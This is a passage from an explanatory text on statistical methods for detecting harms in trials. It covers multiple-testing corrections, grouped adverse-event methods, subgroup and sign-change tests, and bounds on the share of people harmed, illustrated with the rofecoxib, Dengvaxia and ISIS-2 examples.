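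Their worked example covers 2,984 American adults who recalled how warm their parents had been. People who recalled warmer parents did better on all 24 measures of later wellbeing, health and behaviour, and 18 of the differences were statistically significant. Because all the results come from the same people, readers can compare the sizes of the effects. Studies of this kind also publish findings of no effect alongside the others. Researchers have less room to adjust the analysis until they get the result they want, because they use the same controls for every outcome, and a choice that improves one result may spoil another.

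An outcome-wide analysis still misses late harms, harms hidden by an average, and outcomes that nobody recorded. Researchers can sometimes recover unrecorded outcomes from text such as conversation logs.

Bias can also cause false findings in studies without randomisation, and Vansteelandt and Dukes show in *On the potential for misuse of outcome-wide study designs* that this becomes more likely as the number of outcomes grows. Suppose the exposure has no effect, but hidden differences between the groups shift every estimate by one standard error (the typical size of a chance error). By their formula, a researcher who tests one outcome at the 5% level has a 17% chance of a false finding. With 25 unrelated outcomes, the chance is 37%, even after the usual correction for multiple tests, which accounts for chance error but not for bias. Vansteelandt and Dukes recommend relying on a model of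 who receives the exposure, because researchers can build it carefully once and use it for every outcome.

### Why multiplicity is harder to handle for harm

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the intervention has no effect on that outcome. Testing at the 5% level counts p-values below 0.05 as significant, so on average 5% of the outcomes an intervention doesn't affect will look significant by chance. If a drug has no effect on any of 50 outcomes, analysts can expect 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 false alarms. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

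The simplest remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, as Spotify does for its success metrics. Statisticians call this the Bonferroni correction. With 50 outcomes, the threshold becomes 0.05/50 = 0.001, and the chance of any false alarm is at most 5%. But the stricter threshold also makes real harms harder to detect. A trial with 80% power to detect a harm at the 5% level has only about 31% power at the 0.1% level, and would need 2.2 times as many people to get back to 80%.

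Few trials have 80% power for any harm to begin with. If the power was 30% before the correction, it is about 3% afterwards.

Investigators looking for benefit can avoid this problem by naming one primary outcome and treating the rest as exploratory. They then don't need to correct for multiple outcomes, as Li, Taljaard and colleagues explain in *An introduction to multiplicity issues in clinical trials*. This approach doesn't work for harms, because nobody can name in advance the one harm that a new drug will cause.

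Demanding strong evidence protects patients from useless drugs when the outcome is a benefit, but can leave them taking dangerous drugs when it is a harm. Under a Bonferroni correction, a company could make its drug look safer by adding irrelevant outcomes, since each one would make the threshold stricter for all the others.

The correction matters less in large studies. VanderWeele and colleagues give an example with 3,929 people and 24 outcomes, in which it raised the smallest effect that would count as significant from 0.061 to 0.095. Although this is an increase of more than half, both effects are small enough that the difference may not matter much. They warn that the correction can matter far more in small and medium-sized trials.

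### Controlling the share of false alarms

The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of raising even one false alarm. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) argued that a false alarm does less damage when it is one of many findings than when it is the only one. They proposed controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the outcomes flagged.

To apply their procedure at 5%, analysts rank the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and give the *k*th one a limit of *k* × 0.05/*m*. They find the last p-value in the ranking that is within its limit, then flag that outcome and all those ranked above it. Here is an invented trial with 1,000 people in each group and ten kinds of adverse event:

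| Rank | Event | Body system | Placebo | Drug | p-value | Limit | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ankle swelling | Heart and circulation | 20 | 44 | 0.002 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | Rash | Skin | 12 | 28 | 0.011 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | Raised blood pressure | Heart and circulation | 30 | 52 | 0.013 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 4 | Palpitations | Heart and circulation | 18 | 33 | 0.033 | 0.020 | No |
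| 5 | Headache | Nervous system | 80 | 106 | 0.045 | 0.025 | No |
| 6 | Nausea | Digestive system | 60 | 71 | 0.32 | 0.030 | No |
| 7 | Dizziness | Nervous system | 40 | 47 | 0.44 | 0.035 | No |
| 8 | Itching | Skin | 25 | 29 | 0.58 | 0.040 | No |
| 9 | Constipation | Digestive system | 35 | 31 | 0.62 | 0.045 | No |
| 10 | Diarrhoea | Digestive system | 45 | 43 | 0.83 | 0.050 | No |

Raised blood pressure is the last event whose p-value is within its limit, so analysts flag it and the two events before it, ankle swelling and rash. They flag rash even though its p-value is slightly over its limit. They would have flagged five events without any correction, and only ankle swelling with Bonferroni.

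The procedure has more power than Bonferroni when a drug causes several harms, because each small p-value raises the limit for the next. If a drug causes only one harm among 50 outcomes, that harm will usually have the smallest p-value, so its limit will be 0.001, the same as under Bonferroni.

### Using related events as evidence

Palpitations did not meet the cutoff in the invented trial, but a doctor would probably worry about them because the drug group also had more ankle swelling and more high blood pressure. One effect on the circulation could cause all three. *Use of the false discovery rate for evaluating clinical safety data* (Mehrotra and Heyse, 2004) built this kind of reasoning into a statistical method called the double false discovery rate.

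Analysts group the events by body system and represent each group by its smallest p-value. They apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to these p-values, then to the p-values within each group, and flag an event only if both it and its group pass.

In the invented trial, the four representative p-values are 0.002 for heart and circulation (limit 0.0125), 0.011 for skin (limit 0.025), 0.045 for the nervous system (limit 0.0375) and 0.32 for digestion (limit 0.05), so the heart and skin groups pass. Within the heart group, the limits are 0.017, 0.033 and 0.05. The p-value for palpitations, 0.033, is now within its limit, and the procedure flags all three heart events. It also flags rash, which passes within the skin group. It doesn't flag headache, because the nervous system group didn't pass.

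This example uses 5% at both stages to keep the arithmetic simple. That doesn't guarantee a false discovery rate of 5% overall, partly because a group with many kinds of event has more chances to produce a small p-value by luck. According to the documentation for JMP, a statistics program, the 2004 method relies on simulations to control the rate, and a later version avoids simulations by applying the adjustment three times.

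Berry and Berry (2004) use related events differently in *Accounting for multiplicities in assessing drug safety*. They estimate the probability that the drug increases each event, with a model that has three levels: kinds of event, body systems, and the whole collection of systems. For event *j* in body system *b*,

log-odds on placebo = γ*_bj*

log-odds on the drug = γ*_bj* + θ*_bj*,

where the log-odds is the logarithm of the chance of having the event divided by the chance of not having it. If θ*_bj* is zero the drug has no effect on the event, and if it is positive the drug makes the event more common. The model treats θ*_bj* as exactly zero with probability π*_b*, and otherwise as a draw from a normal distribution. Each body system has its own π*_b* and its own normal distribution, which analysts estimate from all the events in that system. These values in turn come from distributions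 shared by all the systems, so evidence from one system can affect estimates in another, though usually less than evidence from within the system does.

A simplified calculation shows how much the other events can matter. Suppose that the counts for palpitations are six times as likely if the drug causes palpitations as if it doesn't. If analysts estimate from the rest of the data that the drug affects one in ten types of heart event, the probability that it causes palpitations is 40% (odds of 6 × 1/9). If they estimate that it affects half of them, the probability is 86% (odds of 6 to 1). The same counts can therefore give a probability above or below a cut-off. Analysts can set a lower cut-off for severe events, where missing a real harm would be worse.

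Carragher (2015) compared these methods in *A Comparison of Some Methods for Detection of Safety Signals*, an unpublished conference paper. He simulated 500 trials, each with 450 people per group and 45 kinds of adverse event. The drug made nine of these more common, so each method had 4,500 real harms to find in total. He used the later version of the double false discovery rate.

| Method | Real harms found | False alarms in 500 trials |
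|---|---|---|
| No correction | 97% | 682 |
| Bonferroni | 72% | 12 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 89% | 114 |
| Double false discovery rate | 96% | 72 |
| Berry and Berry | 96% | 9 |

Both methods that group outcomes found almost as many harms as uncorrected testing, with far fewer false alarms. When Carragher changed the Berry and Berry model to rule out effects of exactly zero, it found nearly every harm but raised 582 false alarms. In a larger trial, with 1,100 people per arm, every method found almost all the harms, but uncorrected testing still raised 707 false alarms.

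The simulation favoured grouping because seven of the nine harms made up an entire body system. Carragher reports smaller differences between the methods when events were independent. Real harms may also span body systems. A drug that promotes blood clots can cause both heart attacks and strokes, but MedDRA, the standard dictionary for coding adverse events, lists heart attacks under the heart and strokes under the nervous system. de Abreu Nunes and colleagues stress that results depend on how analysts group events, and that experts should justify the groups beforehand. Tree-based scanning, a method used to monitor products after release, searches several levels of grouping at once.

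### Rofecoxib

Investigators recorded and published the harm from rofecoxib years before the drug was withdrawn. Merck sold rofecoxib, under the name Vioxx, as a painkiller gentler on the stomach than older drugs such as naproxen. The VIGOR trial compared the two drugs in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis, followed for a median of nine months. Bombardier, Laine and colleagues published the results in 2000, in *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen in Patients with Rheumatoid Arthritis*.

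Rofecoxib did better than naproxen on the primary outcome, which was ulcers, bleeding and similar events in the upper gut. There were 56 such events on rofecoxib and 121 on naproxen, or 2.1 and 4.5 per 100 patient-years (a patient-year is one person followed for one year). But 0.4% of the rofecoxib group had heart attacks (17 heart attacks), compared with 0.1% of the naproxen group (4). In 2005 the journal's editors reported that the article had left out three more heart attacks, all in the rofecoxib group, which raised that group's count to 20.

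The investigators suggested that naproxen had prevented heart attacks. Like aspirin, it stops blood platelets from clumping together, but rofecoxib doesn't. On this view, the 17 heart attacks in the rofecoxib group were a normal number, and the 4 in the naproxen group were unusually few. VIGOR had no placebo group, so its data could not show whether this explanation was right.

The naproxen explanation looks doubtful because naproxen would have had to prevent about three-quarters of heart attacks to account for the whole difference, while aspirin prevents roughly a third of non-fatal ones in people at high risk. But the three-quarters estimate was based on only 21 heart attacks, and its confidence interval included a reduction as small as 30%. These data therefore didn't rule out the naproxen explanation, but it wasn't safe to rely on it.

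A standard correction for testing many outcomes would have made the warning easier to dismiss. A simple test of 17 heart attacks against 4 gives a p-value of about 0.007, and 20 against 4 gives about 0.0015. Neither would be significant after a Bonferroni correction for 50 outcomes.

The answer came from APPROVe, a trial of whether rofecoxib could prevent bowel polyps. It compared the drug with a placebo in 2,586 people, so naproxen could not explain any difference. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reported that 46 people on rofecoxib had a heart attack, a stroke or another event linked to blood clots, compared with 26 on placebo. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patient-years, or about one extra event for every 140 people who took the drug for a year. Naproxen may still have protected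 some patients in VIGOR, but rofecoxib itself caused harm. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, almost four years after the VIGOR paper appeared.

### False scares and unused data

Anyone who searches enough outcomes will find one that looks worse. Mehrotra and Heyse warn that too many false positives can needlessly complicate the safety record of a safe drug or vaccine. A scare may also lead patients to stop taking a medicine they need.

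Defenders of wide searches reply that a search only produces signals, which are events that need further study. De Abreu Nunes and colleagues want analysts to treat the search as exploratory and not claim that the drug caused those events. Researchers can try to confirm a signal in a second sample. *The EUROmediCAT Network and Databases* describes how this works in a European database of birth defects and the medicines mothers took during pregnancy. Several statistical methods, including the double false discovery rate, perform about equally well there. The most important step comes afterwards, when experts rank the signals by strength and biological plausibility, read the earlier research and analyse the data further.

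VanderWeele and colleagues add that researchers often publish separate papers on different outcomes from the same data without correcting for the number of papers. It therefore makes little sense to forbid them to discuss the same results in a single paper. They recommend reporting every p-value along with the number of tests and the corrected threshold, so that readers can judge the evidence.

This is a good reply as long as someone follows up the signals. After VIGOR, the decisive evidence came from a trial designed to study polyps. A rule that kept the heart attacks out of the VIGOR paper to prevent a possible false alarm would have removed an early warning of a real harm.

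In practice, trials mostly analyse harms too little. *Statistical methods for the analysis of adverse event data* (Phillips, Sauzet and Cornelius, 2020) reports that investigators rarely use statistical methods for harms and rely on simple displays such as tables of counts, although the review found 73 methods. De Abreu Nunes and colleagues later identified 18 methods that use groups of related events, but saw little sign that trials were adopting them, which they attribute to a lack of awareness, guidance and ready-made software. International guidance on trial statistics emphasises descriptive summaries, confidence intervals and graphs, and hardly mentions specialised methods for adverse events.

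De Abreu Nunes and colleagues knew of no evaluation by anyone except the developers for 12 of the 18 methods. Only one method takes severity into account, and only one counts repeated events in the same person, so most count a single mild headache the same as months of severe ones.

Under the 2025 CONSORT checklist, trial reports should list all harms in each group and, where relevant, discuss the number of analyses as a limitation. A full table of harms is useful even if the investigators don't analyze it further, because 15 of the 18 methods work from summary counts and other researchers can apply them without access to individual patients' records.

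## Finding who is harmed when the average improves

Even a search across many outcomes can miss harm to a minority, because an outcome can improve on average while getting worse for them. To find such harm, analysts have to compare the intervention's effect across different groups of people.

### Effects that vary and effects that reverse

The results of testing each subgroup separately are easy to misread. Suppose a trial estimates that a drug lowers the risk of stroke by 2 percentage points in men and 1 point in women, each with a standard error of 0.8 points. The result is statistically significant only for men, so a reader may conclude that the drug works only in men. But chance could easily produce the 1-point difference between the two estimates.

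An interaction test checks the gap itself. For two subgroups with estimated effects *d*₁ and *d*₂ and standard errors *SE*₁ and *SE*₂, analysts calculate

*z* = (*d*₁ − *d*₂) / √(*SE*₁² + *SE*₂²).

In this example, *z* is 0.88, which is not significant at the 5% level because it lies between −1.96 and 1.96. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* recommends giving more weight to subgroup results when the interaction is significant, especially if it comes from one of a few subgroups defined in advance. Otherwise, the overall result should guide the treatment of individuals. This advice is reasonable in a large trial, but in a small one a real harm to a subgroup will often produce no significant interaction.

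A significant interaction shows that the effect differs between subgroups, but not that anyone is harmed. In a quantitative interaction, the effect varies in size but not direction. Tamoxifen, for example, helps women with early breast cancer whether or not their tumours have oestrogen receptors, but it helps those with the receptors more. In a qualitative interaction, the effect changes direction, so the intervention helps some people and harms others. *Multiple testing when many p-values are uniformly conservative* (Zhao, Small and Su, 2017) gives the example of tranexamic acid, a drug for injured patients who are bleeding. In a large trial, it reduced deaths from bleeding when doctors gave it within three hours of the injury, and increased them when doctors gave it later.

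Whether a quantitative interaction exists can depend on the scale used to measure the effect. If a drug cuts one group's risk from 10% to 5% and another's from 2% to 1%, it halves the risk in both, so there is no interaction on a ratio scale. In percentage points, the first group gains five times as much. A change of sign doesn't depend on the scale, since a risk that rises on one also rises on the other. Dukes, Stensrud and colleagues (2024), in *Nonparametric tests of treatment effect homogeneity for policy-makers*, add that a change of sign matters more to anyone who wants to avoid harm, but is usually harder to detect.

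### Testing for a change of sign

Gail and Simon published the most widely used test for a qualitative interaction in 1985. Analysts calculate each subgroup's effect, counting benefit as positive and harm as negative, divide it by its standard error and square the result. They then add up the squares for the subgroups that seem to benefit (*Q*⁺) and, separately, for those that seem to be worse off (*Q*⁻). The test statistic *Q* is the smaller of the two totals, because a claim that an intervention helps some people and harms others needs evidence for both halves. With *K* subgroups, the p-value is

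*p* = Σ C(*K* − 1, *k*) × (½)^(*K* − 1) × P(χ²*ₖ* > *Q*), summed from *k* = 1 to *K* − 1.

Here C(*K* − 1, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *K* − 1, and χ²*ₖ* is a chi-squared variable with *k* degrees of freedom, which behaves like the sum of *k* squared chance errors. With two subgroups, the formula reduces to ½ × P(χ²₁ > *Q*). Hudson and Shojaie (2020) explain in *Statistical Inference for Qualitative Interactions with Applications to Precision Medicine* that the test then finds an interaction only if one subgroup benefits significantly and the other is significantly harmed.

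Gail and Simon applied their test to a trial of 1,260 women with breast cancer. All the women had chemotherapy with two drugs, and some also took tamoxifen. *Simultaneous directional inference* (2023) reproduces the percentages who were alive and free of disease after three years, in four subgroups defined by age and by the level of progesterone receptors in the tumour:

| Subgroup | Without tamoxifen | With tamoxifen | Difference (standard error) | Squared ratio |
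|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50, low receptor level | 43.6% | 59.9% | +16.3 points (7.9) | 4.3 |
| 50 or over, low receptor level | 63.9% | 52.6% | −11.3 points (6.9) | 2.7 |
| Under 50, high receptor level | 69.8% | 65.1% | −4.7 points (6.1) | 0.6 |
| 50 or over, high receptor level | 79.0% | 63.9% | −15.1 points (5.5) | 7.6 |

*Q*⁺ is 4.3 and *Q*⁻ is 10.9, so *Q* is 4.3 and the p-value is 0.088. An ordinary interaction test on the same figures gives a p-value of about 0.01. These results are good evidence that tamoxifen's effect varied between these subgroups, but not enough to conclude that it helped some women and harmed others.

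Other tests can give a different answer from the same data. Zhao and colleagues argue that the usual corrections for multiple tests are too strict here, because they allow for lucky results even in subgroups that clearly point the other way. Their method tests for benefit using only the subgroups that seem to benefit, and for harm using only those that seem to be harmed. Analysts then double each p-value to correct for choosing the subgroups this way. In the breast cancer trial, only one subgroup points to benefit. Its p-value of 0.020 doubles to 0.040, and the evidence for harm is stronger, so the overall result is significant. Investigators who picked their test after seeing these figures could report whichever conclusion they preferred, so they need to name the test in the protocol.

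Analysts can sometimes show that an intervention fails some groups without being able to say which. *Simultaneous directional inference* reanalyses data from 56 American schools that replaced the long summer holiday with shorter, more frequent breaks. Pupils' achievement improved on average. With 95% confidence, between 10 and 53 of the schools benefited, so the new calendar had no effect or did harm in at least three. The analysis identified four schools that benefited, but none that didn't.

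When a trial has shown a clear average benefit, somebody must be benefiting, so analysts need only test for harm. They still have to correct for the number of subgroups they examine.

### The number of people needed

Testing for harm in a subgroup requires enough people in that subgroup. In the earlier stroke example, the harm raises the risk of a bad event from 2% to 3% in the susceptible tenth. By the formula already given for comparing two risks, a trial needs about 3,800 people from the subgroup in each arm to have 80% power to detect this increase. If the subgroup makes up a tenth of the participants, the trial needs about 38,000 people per arm in total.

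A trial with 3,800 people per arm would include only 380 from the subgroup in each, giving it about 14% power to detect the harm. An ordinary interaction test, which compares the subgroup's rise of 1 point with everyone else's fall of 0.2 points, would need about 29,000 people per arm for 80% power. That is fewer than the 38,000 needed to detect the harm in the subgroup alone, because a 1.2-point difference between the two effects is easier to detect than a 1-point rise.

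The standard tests for a change of sign don't solve this problem. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* describes both Gail and Simon's test and its main early rival as not very powerful. Investigators who suspect in advance that a subgroup is at risk can recruit more of its members. If half the participants came from the susceptible tenth, 7,600 per arm would be enough, but investigators would then need to reweight the trial's overall average to describe the whole population.

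Researchers can also pool the individual records of several trials. *Effect Modification Analyses in Individual Participant Data Meta-Analyses* reviewed such studies and found that they often need more rigour. It recommends stating beforehand which subgroups will be compared and which way the effect is expected to differ. Analysts should also keep comparisons within each trial separate from comparisons between trials, since trials differ in many ways besides their participants' traits. They should avoid dividing a continuous trait such as age into bands, because this discards information and lets the choice of cut-off affect the result.

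### Searching for groups that nobody named

All these methods start from a list of subgroups, but the susceptible people may share a combination of traits that nobody thought to list, such as being over 70, underweight and on a particular blood-pressure drug. With 20 yes-or-no traits there are over a million combinations, too many to test one by one.

Stefan Wager and Susan Athey developed causal forests to estimate how an intervention's effect varies with people's traits. The method begins with a decision tree, which splits participants by one trait after another. In a causal tree, the splits are chosen to separate people whom the intervention affects differently, rather than people with good and bad results as in an ordinary tree. Each final group contains both treated and untreated people, and the difference between their average results estimates the effect in that group. A single tree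 is unstable, so the software grows thousands on random subsets of the data and averages them to estimate the effect for any combination of the recorded traits.

Because the software chooses splits that make the effects look different, it will find some that look different by luck. Suppose a drug has no effect on anyone, 10% of people have a bad event, and analysts compare 20 separate subgroups with 500 treated and 500 untreated people in each. On average, the event rate in the worst-looking subgroup will look about 3.5 percentage points higher with the drug. There is a 40% chance that at least one subgroup will show a statistically significant harm. If analysts tested the drug in new people like those in the worst-looking subgroup, the average difference would be zero.

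For this reason, analysts must not estimate a group's effect from the same data they used to find the group. Wager and Athey build what they call honest trees, using some people in each tree to choose the splits and others to estimate the effects in the final groups.

Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues proposed a simpler check that works with any prediction method. Analysts randomly divide the participants in half and use one half to build a model that predicts the intervention's effect from people's traits. They then apply the model to the other half, sort those people from the worst predicted effect to the best, and divide them into, say, five equal groups. Within each group, they compare treated and untreated people. If treated people in the group with the worst predictions do worse than untreated people in it, analysts have found a harmed group and can look at what its members have in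 common. Because the result depends on the random split, they repeat the process with many different splits and combine the results.

This approach measures effects in groups ranked by an imperfect model, so the model's errors carry over into the results, as Kallus (2022) points out in *Treatment Effect Risk*. Splitting the data also leaves fewer people for each step, which is the biggest problem when the harmed group is small.

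Dukes and colleagues therefore propose a test that uses all participants at once. They consider a class of rules for deciding whom to treat, such as "treat everyone below a certain age", and look for the rule that would produce the best results. They then test whether that rule would do better than both treating everyone and treating no one, using a p-value that accounts for the search. In the stroke example, the best rule would be to treat everyone except the susceptible tenth. The test is valid even if the class leaves out the best rule, but it is then less likely to detect the harm. Neither this test nor a causal forest can find a group defined by an unrecorded trait.

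### Why no trial can count the people it harmed

Even an infinitely large trial usually can't show how many individuals an intervention harmed. If someone cancels a subscription after a website change, analysts can't see whether that person would have cancelled with the old version, because each person gets only one version. In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) works out what a trial can establish instead when the outcome is either a success or a failure. He defines the fraction negatively affected as the share of people who would succeed without the intervention but fail with it.

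Suppose that success rises from 60% to 65%. At least two very different populations would produce exactly this result:

| What would happen to each person | Nobody harmed | As many harmed as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Success either way | 60% | 25% |
| Failure without it, success with it (helped) | 5% | 40% |
| Success without it, failure with it (harmed) | 0% | 35% |
| Failure either way | 35% | 0% |

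In both columns 60% succeed without the intervention and 65% with it. The fraction harmed could be anything from 0% to 35%. It can't be higher, because everyone harmed fails with the intervention and only 35% fail. In general, if the success rates are *p*₀ without the intervention and *p*₁ with it, the fraction harmed lies between

max(0, *p*₀ − *p*₁) and min(*p*₀, 1 − *p*₁).

Information about people's traits can bring these limits closer together, whereas a larger trial only measures *p*₀ and *p*₁ more precisely. Kallus calculates both limits separately for each kind of person, then averages them across the population. Suppose that in one recognisable fifth of people, success falls from 60% to 45%. At least 15% of that fifth must have been harmed, which is 3% of the whole population, so the lower limit rises from 0% to 3%. Success among the other four fifths must have risen to 70% to give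 the same overall figure, and the upper limit stays at 35%.

To lower the upper limit, analysts need traits that predict success well. For example, success might rise from 95% to 98% in one half of the population and from 25% to 32% in the other, which gives the same overall rates as before, 60% and 65%. At most 2% of the first half can have been harmed, because only 2% fail with the intervention. At most 25% of the second half can have been harmed, because only 25% succeed without it. The upper limit for the whole population falls to 13.5%. Kallus proves that the two limits meet only in extreme cases, where people with the same traits would all have the same result under at least one of the two versions.

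He also suggests looking at the size of the harm, through the average effect among the worst affected, such as the 10% of people for whom the intervention does least good or most harm. Trials can't observe this directly either. In one of his examples, a measure such as a test score has the same bell-shaped spread with and without an intervention, which raises the average slightly, say by 0.1 standard deviations. If everyone gains equally, the worst-affected tenth also gain 0.1. But if the correlation between people's scores with and without the intervention is only 0.5, that tenth lose 1.65 standard deviations on average. The trial data would look the same in both cases.

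Analysts can still put a limit on the average effect among the worst-affected tenth. They predict each person's effect from their traits and calculate the average effect among the tenth with the worst predictions. The average effect among the tenth who are truly worst affected must be at least as bad, because no other tenth fares worse. In the example of the recognisable fifth, success among the worst-affected fifth must therefore fall by at least 15 percentage points. It could fall by as much as 100 points if everyone in that fifth would have succeeded without the intervention and failed with it. For measures such as income, analysts can also calculate how bad the effect could be. They use the average and spread of results, with and without the intervention, among people with the same traits, and suppose that those who would do best without the intervention do worst with it. The answer is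 less pessimistic if they assume that the same people tend to do well either way.

Kallus applied this to a hypothetical change in job-search counselling in France. He found that the change would bring a small average benefit but harm a substantial part of the population.

Some economists think policymakers should compare only the overall spread of results under each policy, which trials do show, and that it doesn't matter which individuals end up where. Kallus objects that this treats a policy as a lottery in which everyone draws a result at random. Someone who loses a job under a new scheme and would have kept it under the old one has a complaint, even if a stranger gained a job at the same time. The economists' position is more convincing when results depend mostly on luck. For example, if a change to a hospital's schedule only alters which patients get the better surgeon, many patients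 may count as harmed even though nobody's prospects got worse.

### The dengue vaccine

Dengvaxia, a dengue vaccine made by Sanofi Pasteur, shows how much can depend on a single unrecorded trait. Dengue is a viral disease with four types. Recovering from one type gives people long-term protection against it, but *Identification of prior dengue-naïve Dengvaxia recipients with an increased risk* explains that their next infection, with a different type, is more likely to be severe. A vaccine might therefore be dangerous if the body responded to it as it does to a first infection.

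Three trials randomly assigned 35,146 children aged 2 to 16 in Asia and Latin America to three doses of the dengue vaccine Dengvaxia or a placebo. *State of the Art on Vaccine Development Against Dengue Infection* reports that among those aged 9 to 16 the vaccine cut confirmed dengue by 47% to 83%, depending on the virus type. According to *Efficacy of Dengue Vaccines in the Prevention of Severe Dengue in Children*, the vaccine also cut hospital admissions for severe dengue by about three quarters over four years in children aged 9 and over.

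In the third and fourth years, vaccinated children in the youngest group, aged 2 to 5, were more than six times as likely as unvaccinated children of the same age to go to hospital with severe dengue. Officials responded with an age limit, recommending the vaccine in 2016 for people aged 9 to 45. In April of that year, the Philippines began vaccinating 9- and 10-year-olds at school. More than 830,000 children received at least one dose.

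Young children may have been in danger because they are less likely to have had dengue, rather than because of their age. If so, a 9-year-old who had never had dengue might face the same danger. *The Impact of the Newly Licensed Dengue Vaccine in Endemic Countries* warned of this before the trials could test it, and modelled the harm to people of any age who had never had dengue. It noted that nobody knew whether the vaccinated children in hospital had previously had the disease.

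The investigators couldn't easily find out, because they had taken blood before vaccination from only a limited number of children. Dengue antibodies in blood taken afterwards could have come from the vaccine itself. However, *Efficacy profile of the CYD-TDV dengue vaccine revealed by Bayesian survival analysis* explains that antibodies against dengue's version of a protein called NS1 point to a real infection, because Dengvaxia is built on the yellow fever vaccine and contains yellow fever's version instead.

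In *Effect of Dengue Serostatus on Dengue Vaccine Safety and Efficacy* (2018), researchers used this test on stored blood from month 13 of the trials. Where they had no sample from before vaccination, they used the result, along with other information, to estimate whether each child had already had dengue. The method isn't perfect, because a child who caught dengue during those 13 months could look like one who had it earlier. They then compared hospital admissions for confirmed dengue over five years. The hazard ratio in the table is the rate of admission among vaccinated children divided by the rate among unvaccinated ones:

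| Children | Admitted, vaccinated | Admitted, unvaccinated | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier dengue, aged 2–16 | 3.06% | 1.87% | 1.75 (1.14–2.70) |
| No earlier dengue, aged 9–16 | 1.57% | 1.09% | 1.41 (0.74–2.68) |
| Earlier dengue, aged 2–16 | 0.75% | 2.47% | 0.32 (0.23–0.45) |
| Earlier dengue, aged 9–16 | 0.38% | 1.88% | 0.21 (0.14–0.31) |

Across all ages, the vaccine cut admissions by about two thirds in children who had already had dengue and raised them by three quarters in those who hadn't. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives a *z* of about 6 for the interaction and a p-value of about 0.005 on Gail and Simon's test, which is strong evidence that the effect changes sign.

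The evidence is weaker for children aged 9 to 16, the group for whom the vaccine was recommended. The interaction is also very clear in this group, with a *z* of almost 5, so earlier infection certainly affected how well the vaccine worked. But Gail and Simon's test gives a p-value of about 0.15, because the interval for children with no earlier dengue runs from a 26% reduction to more than a doubling. For severe dengue in the same children, the hazard ratio was 2.44 (interval 0.47 to 12.56). *Dengue Vaccine* (2021), the recommendations of the US advisory committee on immunisation, attributes the lack of significance to the small number of children. It was still reasonable to worry about these children, given the clear harm across all ages and the known danger of second infections. CIDRAP's *Vaccine trial shows more hospitalizations for dengue-naive kids* quotes the researchers as saying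 that age might have its own effect, but that undetected earlier infections could also explain the pattern.

The timing of the harm made it harder to detect. *Dengue Vaccine* reports that the relative risk for children with no earlier dengue was lowest in the first two years after vaccination and peaked in the third, although the yearly estimates are imprecise. The trials' active monitoring ended at month 25 (*GRADE TABLE 2b*, 2020), and the investigators then relied on hospital records.

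The vaccine probably still prevented far more illness in the Philippines than it caused. *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees* assumes that 15% of the vaccinated children, or about 125,000, had never had dengue. It estimates that over five years the programme would prevent about 18 hospital admissions for each one it caused. The figures for ages 9 to 16 show where this comes from. Vaccination prevents 1.50 admissions per 100 children with earlier dengue and causes 0.48 per 100 children without it, so the ratio is

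(0.85 × 1.50) / (0.15 × 0.48) ≈ 18.

In a place where half the children had never had dengue, the same calculation would give a ratio of only about 3.

Health authorities didn't have to accept this trade, because a blood test can identify most of the children at risk. In November 2017, after the first results of the reanalysis, the recommendation changed to vaccinating only people with a confirmed earlier infection. The World Health Organization's 2018 recommendation kept the age range of 9 to 45 but also required evidence of earlier infection. The remaining danger comes from errors in the test. According to *Dengue Vaccine*, the most important adverse event is severe dengue in a child who falsely tested positive for earlier infection.

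### Star signs and credible subgroups

Believing a false subgroup finding can also lead to deaths. ISIS-2, a trial published in 1988, randomised 17,187 people with suspected heart attacks and found that aspirin cut deaths from heart and blood-vessel disease over five weeks from 11.8% to 9.4%. As a warning about subgroups, the investigators divided the patients by star sign and found that deaths were 9% higher with aspirin among people born under Gemini or Libra, but 28% lower among everyone else.

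The apparent harm to those two signs was well within the range of chance. Gail and Simon's test gives a p-value of about 0.24, even without any allowance for how the two signs were chosen. A careless analyst could make the harm look real with an interaction test that compares them with the other ten signs, which gives a p-value of about 0.003. But there are 66 ways to pick two signs out of twelve, and an analyst who picks the pair with the worst results can expect a small p-value. If doctors had believed the harm was real and withheld aspirin from Geminis and Libras, about 24 more of every 1,000 would have died, assuming aspirin helped them as much as it helped the average patient.

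Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020), in *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses*, turned this kind of judgement into a questionnaire called ICEMAN. For a single trial it has five core questions. Users choose one of four answers to each, then rate the subgroup finding's credibility on a scale from very low to high. Here is how the star signs and the dengue vaccine compare:

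| Question | Star signs in ISIS-2 | Earlier infection and Dengvaxia |
|---|---|---|
| Did the investigators correctly predict the direction of the difference? | No | Other researchers had predicted it before the reanalysis |
| Does earlier evidence support it? | No | Yes, second infections were known to be more severe |
| Does an interaction test suggest that chance is an unlikely explanation? | Only if analysts ignore how they chose the signs | Yes, very strongly |
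| Did they test only a few traits, or allow for the number tested? | No | Yes, the reanalysis focused on earlier infection |
| If the trait is continuous, did they avoid arbitrary cut-offs? | Does not apply | Mostly, though they inferred infection from antibody levels |

These questions help most with findings from a wide search, and less when the data needed to answer them don't exist. In early 2016 the suspicion about Dengvaxia already had a plausible mechanism and a predicted direction, but nobody could run a convincing interaction test, so a strict reader would have rated it weak. The investigators could have tested the suspicion before the school programme began if they had stored blood from every child before the first dose.

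## Stopping a trial early for harm

When evidence of harm builds up during a trial, someone has to decide whether it is strong enough to justify stopping. More participants get hurt if the trial stops too late, but stopping too soon may mean losing a useful treatment because of a run of bad luck.

### What a monitoring committee does

In large drug trials, the job of watching for harm usually goes to a data monitoring committee, made up of doctors, statisticians and other experts who don't run the trial. At set times the committee sees the results so far for each treatment group, including deaths and other adverse events. The investigators normally don't see these results, because someone who knew which group was doing worse might treat patients differently or stop recruiting.

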